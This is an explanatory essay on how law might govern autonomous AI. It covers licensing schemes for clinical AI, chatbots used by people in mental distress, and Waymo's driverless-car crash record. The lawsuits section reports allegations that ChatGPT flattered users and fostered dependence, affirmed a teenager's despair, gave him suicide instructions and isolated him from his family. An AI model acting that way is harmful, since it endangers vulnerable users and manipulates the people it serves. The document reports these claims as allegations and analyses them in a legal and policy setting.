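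Making developers liable for a licensed program's errors is sensible, since it mostly puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the mistake, and the maker of IDx-DR already accepts liability by contract. But it also gives developers a reason to prefer supervision, because a company that can sell its program with a doctor's signature attached has little to gain from a licence that makes it pay for every error. Under supervision, a doctor who signs 200 renewals a day would be liable for a program she has no time to check.

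### A national licence

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, *JAMA*, April 2026) focuses on AI that makes decisions without a clinician reviewing each case, mainly because of the shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argues that AI can help existing doctors see more patients, but not enough to make up a shortfall of tens of thousands, and that only systems that work with little or no supervision would add real capacity.

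Bergman's proposed exam is more specific than Bressman's. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. The licence would cover a defined scope in a particular setting and last a year or two. Bergman gives the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI might take patients' histories and recommend next steps there, but a clinician would still have to prescribe.

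The exam is the weakest part of the scheme, because it was designed for people and the leading models would pass it easily. A student who can answer questions about kidney failure has usually also learned to notice when a patient is confused, but a program with the same score may not have. Most of the useful evidence would therefore have to come from the supervised period. Bergman also wants every hospital to test the AI on its own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, as a warning against relying on the vendor's results.

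Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. States would still control matters such as supervision and enforcement. The FDA has moved in a similar direction on its own. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on testing the competence of generative AI with methods loosely inspired by how doctors are trained and evaluated. The paper is far from being a rule. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is not even draft guidance and contains 26 questions for the public.

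### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The most detailed proposal comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The institute writes model bills for state legislatures. It published version 2.0 of its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in August. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that version 2.1 followed on 25 September.

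Under version 2.0, a company, rather than the program, holds the licence. Each licence combines a class, based on the kind of service, with a level of autonomy.

| Class or level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Services that don't rely on FDA clearance | A prescription service regulated only by the state |
| Class B | Services that rely on FDA clearance | An eye test such as IDx-DR |
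| Class C | Therapy, coaching or monitoring without diagnosis | A coach for people already diagnosed with diabetes |
| L0 | Exempt systems whose makers want a licence anyway, for instance to get paid | A program that suggests questions for a check-up |
| L1 | Advice on critical or urgent conditions that stands in for a clinician's judgment | A program that advises on a suspected stroke |
| L2 | Action under a clinician who can intervene | A program that adjusts doses while a doctor watches |
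| L3 | Action without supervision of each case | Renewals that doctors check only by sampling |

Under the bill, a program needs no licence to give advice about non-critical chronic conditions, even directly to patients, as long as the patient is expected to decide what to do. Carol could therefore ask an unlicensed program whether to stop taking lisinopril. The bill regulates programs that act more strictly than those that advise, but a patient who has no doctor may well treat the advice as an instruction.

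The state has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and another 90 to decide on it, with 30 more if the company's plans need a full research ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once a company official swears that it meets the insurance, safety and other requirements. This licence lasts for 90 days or until the state decides. Deadlines are a reasonable way to stop officials from stalling an application. But the bill makes no exception for L3, so if an understaffed office misses the deadline, a program could prescribe for three months without any state official having tested it.

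An ordinary provisional licence normally lasts at least two years. To get a full licence, the company must show that its service performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician. Until then, the state can limit the number of patients, the area served and the conditions treated, and can require doctors to review a set number of cases. The limits on numbers and area don't apply to consenting patients who are terminally or severely ill, or who can't get a timely appointment, if a doctor refers them or vouches for their need. Many of these patients, who have the most to gain from extra care, would also be harmed most by a mistake.

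The bill makes general restrictions hard to pass. Any rule that materially narrows what licensed companies may do needs a two-thirds vote, or six votes, from a nine-member advisory board. The board has four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as technology, ethics and health administration, so the four experts could block a restriction that all the other members supported. The state must also publish findings that there is substantial evidence of a risk to patients and that no milder rule would deal with it.

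The Cicero Institute says the two-thirds vote is meant to stop doctors from protecting their own business. That worry is fair, but four clinicians on a board of nine can't win even a simple majority by themselves, so the rule mainly protects companies from restrictions that have support beyond the medical profession. In *The AI Medical Services Act*, the first version of the institute's model bill, an independent board of eleven would also have granted and revoked licences. In version 2.0, a state official does that and the board only advises, though it can still veto new restrictions.

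Patients would have much better legal protection than under Doctronic's terms of service. The company would owe them the duties of a health care provider and would have to carry malpractice insurance. During the trial period, the bill caps damages for harms such as pain and suffering, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. It doesn't cap damages for financial losses, so after a stroke Carol could still claim the full cost of her care.

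The insurance might run out, though. The bill's example is a policy that pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. If one faulty update injured 30 people with valid claims of $1 million each, the policy would cover an average of only $100,000 per person. The bill does say that cover should reflect the number of patients, and regulators would need to take that seriously.

### Bills in Congress and the states

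U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

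The Cicero Institute's model has not done much better. Iowa lawmakers advanced a version in March 2026, but the institute's lobbyist was the only person to speak in favour at the hearing, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). A group of independent physicians wanted a trained human to remain as a safety check. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) records no action after a committee meeting on 1 April. Idaho's version also got no further than a committee, according to BillTrack50's *ID H0945* (2026). The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, thought the bill regulated too much and gave it a score of −6, objecting among other things to a new board and a new licensing programme.

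Similar proposals may appear in other states. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act*, but its members must vote on the draft before it becomes official policy. Utah's draft law for 2027 would also hold the company accountable as a provider, according to Nonalgorithmic.

Other states are going the opposite way. The American College of Surgeons (2026) describes a Delaware bill that would bar AI from being licensed as a nurse, physician or physician assistant. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites Maine and Arizona as examples of a wider effort to restrict autonomous clinical decisions and require clinicians to tell patients about AI. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two bills on AI in medicine and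 vetoed two others. The result leaves professional judgment with the clinician, but one of the vetoed bills dealt with protecting clinicians who overrule an algorithm, which might have helped doctors whose hospitals object when they do so.

Proposals to license AI as a clinician are a small part of all bills on AI in health care. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) cites a count of more than 280 such bills in the first half of 2026, of which 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

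### Who holds the licence, and what happens after an update

It makes sense to examine a program, but a program can't pay damages or attend a hearing. A company can do both, but it could pass the test with one program and then treat patients with another. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside Bressman's proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and say that responsibility for errors "remains a thorny question". The best answer is probably to license a company to offer one tested version of a program for stated purposes, though this would make the licence quite similar to device clearance.

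Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, rejects the comparison with clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) quotes him as calling an AI agent "a technology product sold for profit", and it can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He wants regulators to check companies' promotional claims independently and to control the conditions of use. A program that adjusts blood pressure medicine on a doctor's recommendation may deserve more trust than the same program offered to anyone who downloads it.

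Updates are a harder problem because a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor who passed her exams last year is still much the same doctor. Under Bressman's yearly tests, a program that got worse in February might treat patients until the following January before a test revealed it. The American Medical Association (AMA) proposes a better rule for the AI that health insurers use to review claims. According to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the AMA wants an audit at least once a year and after every material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines. Licensing boards could adopt the same rule for AI that treats patients.

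The Cicero Institute's bill requires annual performance reports and lets the state suspend a company whose results get worse, but it doesn't expressly require a new test after an update. Companies must keep a copy of every version for two years so that investigators can rerun the decision about a particular patient, but they don't have to keep parts they can't access, such as another firm's language model. If a renewal service ran on such a model, investigators looking into Carol's stroke could recover the instructions the company gave the model but perhaps not the model itself.

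### Expertise and discipline

Medical boards know how to judge doctors, but Rittenberg and colleagues doubt anyone has yet shown that a similar body could have the expertise to judge AI. In Utah, the doctors and the AI specialists sit on separate bodies. Even a board with both would have no agreed standard to apply. In Tanner's report, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a program that detects sepsis. The medical boards' national federation is now pressing for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses or renews prescriptions, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026).

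Whether or not software can be punished, a board can protect patients by restricting or suspending it. In some ways this is easier than disciplining a doctor, because a patch can correct every copy of a program at once. But a suspension also stops every copy. A suspended doctor's patients can usually go to a colleague, but if a board suspends a program that serves fifty rural clinics, their patients may have nobody else to see, since the shortage of doctors was the reason for licensing the program. The board would then be under great pressure to leave a mediocre program running.

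The Cicero Institute's bill deals with part of this problem by requiring every company to have a plan for losing its licence, including the transfer of patients' records within 72 hours. These records are not much use without someone to read them, so a state that licenses AI for places without doctors should also arrange human cover before it needs to suspend a licence.

A board also has to decide which services a suspension covers. Several companies may have built their services on the same language model, so if one service starts recommending dangerous doses, the others may have the same fault. A public database of disciplined programs would help only if it also named the underlying models.

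### Whether the law should require a doctor's approval

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) that requiring a doctor in every case will make care worse. They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who try to correct its errors will probably introduce more than they remove. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030.

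Their evidence on teams of people and AI is fairly strong. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which is described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining the two improved results where people were better than AI, but adding a person made results worse where AI was better. That fits the mammogram study, though it is weaker evidence about doctors who have examined the patient themselves.

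The evidence that AI is better comes mostly from simulated cases, as the *JAMA* article acknowledges. One exception is a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting insulin is a narrow task, with a blood sugar reading to guide each step.

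In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial is a good reason to measure outcomes, but it is a weak argument for keeping doctors in charge because the AI was advising clinicians.

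Three of the article's four authors have financial interests in health care or AI. According to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, Ezekiel Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in health care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The fourth author is Emanuel's research assistant. These ties are a reason to look carefully at which studies the authors chose and at their forecast for 2030, though they don't make the 106 experiments wrong.

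Doctors have an interest in the outcome too. The American College of Physicians thinks AI should have only "a supportive role in clinical decision-making". In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA answers "Not AI". In June 2026 its delegates voted to seek laws requiring autonomous AI to work within a doctor-led team, at the direction of the treating doctor, though they also asked for a study of licensing. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

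Most people would probably say no, but chest pain is the AMA's strongest example, because the patient needs an examination and possibly a procedure, and a doctor is already in the building. Renewing Carol's lisinopril is a much harder case for the AMA. If a treating doctor must direct the AI, the Utah adults who have no primary care doctor might not get a renewal at all.

Licensing does not settle this dispute. Emanuel also co-wrote the national licensing proposal with Robert Wachter, who thinks that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". They were able to agree on a licence because it can require a doctor's approval for some tasks and not for others. To decide which tasks need approval, a licensing board could randomly assign patients to the program alone or to the program with a doctor's approval, and compare how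 many in each group are hospitalised.

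## Chatbots used by people in mental distress

A licensing scheme depends on a company admitting that its program does clinical work. The makers of general-purpose chatbots mostly say that theirs don't, but people confide in the chatbots anyway. Suppose Daniel has lost his job and uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write application letters. After months of rejections he is sleeping badly, and at three one morning he types that he can't see the point of carrying on. He had only delegated a writing task, but now he depends on how the chatbot responds to a message he never planned to send. The parents in the earlier example chose their sitter to look after a child, whereas nobody chose ChatGPT to look after Daniel, and his family and doctor don't know that he is talking to it.

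### How many people confide in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The shares of users and the test scores below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society used in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

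| Sign of distress | Weekly users | People | Test score before update | Test score after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The numbers of people are rough, and some users belong in more than one row. OpenAI admits that software can't find a useful share of such rare conversations without also flagging harmless ones. Wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people a week. But the first row counts only explicit signs, so it might leave Daniel out.

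The test scores are the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards in conversations chosen to be difficult. The lower scores are from a version of GPT-5 released in August 2025, which gave an acceptable answer about a quarter of the time in the difficult conversations about severe symptoms. The improvement is large, and newer models may do better still. But OpenAI wrote the standards, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another about an answer only 71–77% of the time. The scores also don't show whether users felt better or were safer after the conversation, which only a study that follows them can measure.

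### The Therabot trial

The best study of this kind tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat patients. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot prompted users every day to say how they were feeling, and users could also start a conversation whenever they liked.

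Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety by 31% and their concerns about eating and weight by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures measure change since the start of the trial, and people on the waiting list also improved. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among those waiting, on a scale from 0 to 27. Therabot therefore seems to account for about 3.5 points of the improvement, which is a good result for a month of use.

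A waiting list is easy to outperform, because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists three reasons the researchers suggested for Therabot's success: its basis in proven therapies, its constant availability and its natural conversation. ChatGPT also has the last two. If those two produced most of the benefit, ChatGPT might have helped the same patients, but the trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot.

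Staff also read the patients' conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable answer, such as medical advice. At that rate of 28 interventions for 106 users, 1.2 million users would need more than 300,000. The researchers warn that such chatbots can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that they also described companion chatbots as "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The trial is good evidence for a purpose-built treatment backed by staff, but Daniel has neither the treatment nor the staff.

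### The families' lawsuits

Most of the public evidence of harm comes from lawsuits, which can't show how common the harm is. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and when more than a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT in a week, some will die whatever it replies. A complaint also gives only one side's account. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, and a family that sues has to state exactly what duty it thinks the company owed.

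In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the characters, and that the company had designed the service to draw children in without protecting them or warning their parents. She relied mainly on a manufacturer's duty to make its product reasonably safe and to warn of its dangers.

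In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech so early in the case, and she accepted that the app could count as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court is likely to decide what caused her son's death.

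Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT began as his homework assistant but over several months came to affirm his feeling that life was meaningless and gave him instructions for suicide. They also say that it isolated him from his family. Their claims include wrongful death, as well as strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

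In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes the petition in which other plaintiffs asked for the cases to be joined. They blame ChatGPT's design for making users dependent, citing its memory for intimate details, show of human empathy, flattery and constant availability. The judge's order settled only how the courts would manage the cases.

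A new judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More families have sued since, including one that lives in Lebanon. The father, Charbel Habib, believes that conversations with ChatGPT convinced his 15-year-old son, Mathias, that someone of his character was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

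### The states' lawsuits

Kentucky sued Character Technologies early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia did the same in separate suits. The same outside lawyers helped to bring these eight suits, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints.

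The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't, particularly for children. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say OpenAI made it flattering and seemingly emotional to keep people using it. The states rely on a seller's duty not to mislead customers. That makes their task easier than the Raines', because a state can show that an advertisement was deceptive without proving what caused a particular death. But penalties in such cases usually go to the state. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also want damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

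No court has ruled on these allegations. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that they may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, so some may be out of date. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, says that some of those protections don't work as intended. OpenAI replies that it keeps improving them, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average isn't very reassuring, because it would hardly change if one teenager in a thousand talked to ChatGPT all night.

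### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, which the court still had to approve.

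American bankruptcy law halts most lawsuits against a company while the case is open. Families who are owed compensation, including any whose settlements the company has not yet paid, must generally file a claim and wait with its other creditors. The money goes first to the costs of the case and to any secured lenders, and ordinary creditors share the rest in proportion to their claims. If $25 million is left for $50 million of ordinary debts, each ordinary creditor gets 50 cents on the dollar. If families then prove another $50 million in claims for deaths and injuries, that falls to 25 cents, and a family with a $4 million claim receives $1 million.

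The buyer of a bankrupt company's business usually takes it free of old claims, so the families may not be able to sue the new owner. They may recover more from the company's insurers, if its policies cover such claims, or from Google, since the halt on lawsuits in bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants. The Cicero Institute's bill would require licensed medical AI companies to carry malpractice insurance, but Character Technologies would not have needed that licence because it describes its service as entertainment.

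Attorneys general from across the country told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. Character.AI says the service will keep running under the buyer, but that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The characters may therefore survive with their adult users still attached to them, while the people the old company harmed get a fraction of what it owes them.

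### Three kinds of law

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000. The law makes it risky to advertise a chatbot as a therapist, which is useful because people in distress are badly placed to check such a claim. But it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that makes no such claim. It could therefore keep a product like Therabot from patients in Illinois without preventing Daniel from using ChatGPT.

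California and New York regulate what a chatbot does in a conversation. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", a term defined broadly enough that it may well include ChatGPT. If users could reasonably think they are talking to a human, the operator must make clear that they are talking to AI. It must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service such as the 988 telephone line. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law, which the state enforces.

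These rules fit the problem better because they don't depend on what a company says its product is for, but they are rather weak. Daniel already knows that ChatGPT is a machine, and that may be why he finds it easier to talk to. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, a boy can die even after a chatbot has referred him to help a hundred times. A crisis procedure should also cover what the chatbot says after it gives a crisis line number, especially in a conversation that lasts months.

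Requiring FDA approval for therapy chatbots, as for other medical devices, would be the most rigorous of the three, since a company would need to run something like the Therabot trial, preferably with a stronger comparison than a waiting list. But a company can avoid the FDA by selling its chatbot as a companion or a general assistant. When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss such devices, the agency had not authorised any that used generative AI for mental health. Approval is also expensive. Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that relied mostly on scripted answers, closed in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

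Device approval and Illinois's ban most affect companies that openly offer treatment. A state that adopts such rules without also regulating general chatbots gives companies a reason to avoid the word "therapy" and to build their products without clinicians.

### Whether inviting dependence creates a duty

In most US states, a passer-by has no legal duty to help a man lying unconscious on the pavement. But a passer-by who takes charge of him must use reasonable care, partly because other people may then leave him to the passer-by. The families' case against OpenAI can be made in much the same way. OpenAI built a product that retains what Daniel told it last week, responds warmly and is always available. The company also says that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space" for people to work through their feelings. If Daniel comes to depend on ChatGPT as a result, OpenAI has arguably taken charge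 of him, whether or not philosophers would say that he trusts the software.

American judges have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions for defendants with a special duty of care, such as hospitals and jails. A chatbot company with something like a carer's duty would lose much of that defence.

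Not every product people lean on makes its owner a carer. Lonely people depend on pubs and radio phone-ins, and the memory that helps ChatGPT with Daniel's application letters also makes it feel like a friend. OpenAI also says it trains its models to encourage users' other relationships. But a publican who can see that a regular is in a terrible state shouldn't keep pouring him drinks and agreeing with him, so the duty ought to depend on what the company knows as well as on how attractive its product is.

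In another case, a woman has sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That may be right about one user's secret plan, but the argument is weaker when people state their intentions openly, because OpenAI has software that looks for explicit signs of suicidal planning. It used that software to estimate that 0.15% of users show such signs.

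The best argument against a strict duty is that it could leave people like Daniel with nobody to talk to. If any conversation about suicide might lead to a lawsuit, a company's cheapest policy is to give him a telephone number and say nothing more, and he might not call it. Many of these people have no other help. Nearly 75% of the people who used Therabot in the trial were receiving no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*.

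This is a good reason not to hold a chatbot company to a therapist's standard, but the law could set a less demanding one. The company could have to take reasonable care that its chatbot keeps talking to Daniel, doesn't encourage or help him to harm himself, doesn't discourage him from telling his family, and keeps trying to put him in touch with a person. If the Raines can prove what they allege, OpenAI failed to meet this standard.

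Putting Daniel in touch with a person is the expensive part. If counsellors spent 20 minutes a week with each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate, they would need 400,000 hours a week, or about 10,000 full-time staff speaking dozens of languages. Some users would also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they thought a stranger might join in, and some of those flagged would not be in distress, such as people writing a novel. OpenAI could deal with much of this by having the chatbot offer a call that Daniel could decline, and far fewer than 10,000 counsellors might then be enough.

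## Driverless cars and the law of who is driving

Daniel came to depend on a chatbot without deciding to, but a passenger in a driverless taxi knows she is handing over the driving. Suppose Ruth takes one home from a concert in Phoenix. For twenty minutes, the software will steer, brake and choose when to pull out in front of a bus. The cyclist in the next lane also depends on that software, though he didn't choose to.

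### The driver's duties

Besides steering, a driver must by law have insurance, stop after a crash, report it, and respond when a police officer comes to the window. In an ordinary car one person usually does all of this, but in a driverless taxi these duties are divided.

| Duty | Ordinary car | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking and obeying signs | The driver | The software |
| Working out a confusing scene | The driver | The software, with advice from remote staff |
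| Insurance and maintenance | The owner or driver | The company |
| Reporting a crash | The driver | The company |
| Answering the police | The driver | The company's staff, usually by phone or through the car's speakers |
| Answering for traffic offences | The driver | Depends on the state |

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the driverless taxis in Phoenix, says a car can contact remote staff for help interpreting an unusual situation. The software still does the driving, so it has discretion over how the car responds, but the company has nearly all the legal duties.

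### How many miles it takes

Human drivers kill many people in total, but very few per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used that rate to ask how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

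Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with a chance *F* of a death in each mile. Their chance of covering *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A clean record is convincing only if cars that dangerous would be unlikely to achieve it, and the usual standard is a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − *F*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

The arithmetic is the same as for review by sampling, with miles in place of decisions. When *F* is 1.09 in 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

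That is the best case, in which no one dies. By the same reasoning, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would have to record about 96 deaths.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models like RAND's rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million, which was calculated without a bell curve, and 96 deaths are enough for the curve to work well.

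Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles might be enough to compare injury rates. Waymo has since driven hundreds of millions of miles, but paying passengers were aboard for much of that distance. The passengers who rode before Ruth, and everyone who shared the road with them, helped supply the evidence she can now look up.

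### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways but includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo has published.

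| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

In its September update, Waymo (2026) also reported 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and good software can't do much to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

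The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has checked Waymo's record in a different way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the incident descriptions that companies had sent to the federal government and counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This excluded many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer that injured anyone.

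In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The evidence also covers only one company. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out that no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily discloses its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the others' crash rates. Ruth can learn almost nothing about the safety of a rival's taxi from Waymo's record.

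### The human benchmark

The size of Waymo's advantage depends as much on the estimate for human drivers as on the cars. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues found a rate of only 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Waymo also gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis do most of their driving, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area.

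Waymo's method probably better reflects the streets its cars use. But even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco would be 47% below the human rate. The cars almost certainly crash less often than human drivers, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues found, so those cars had no passengers to injure. Waymo answers this well by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set them off fell by 82% as well.

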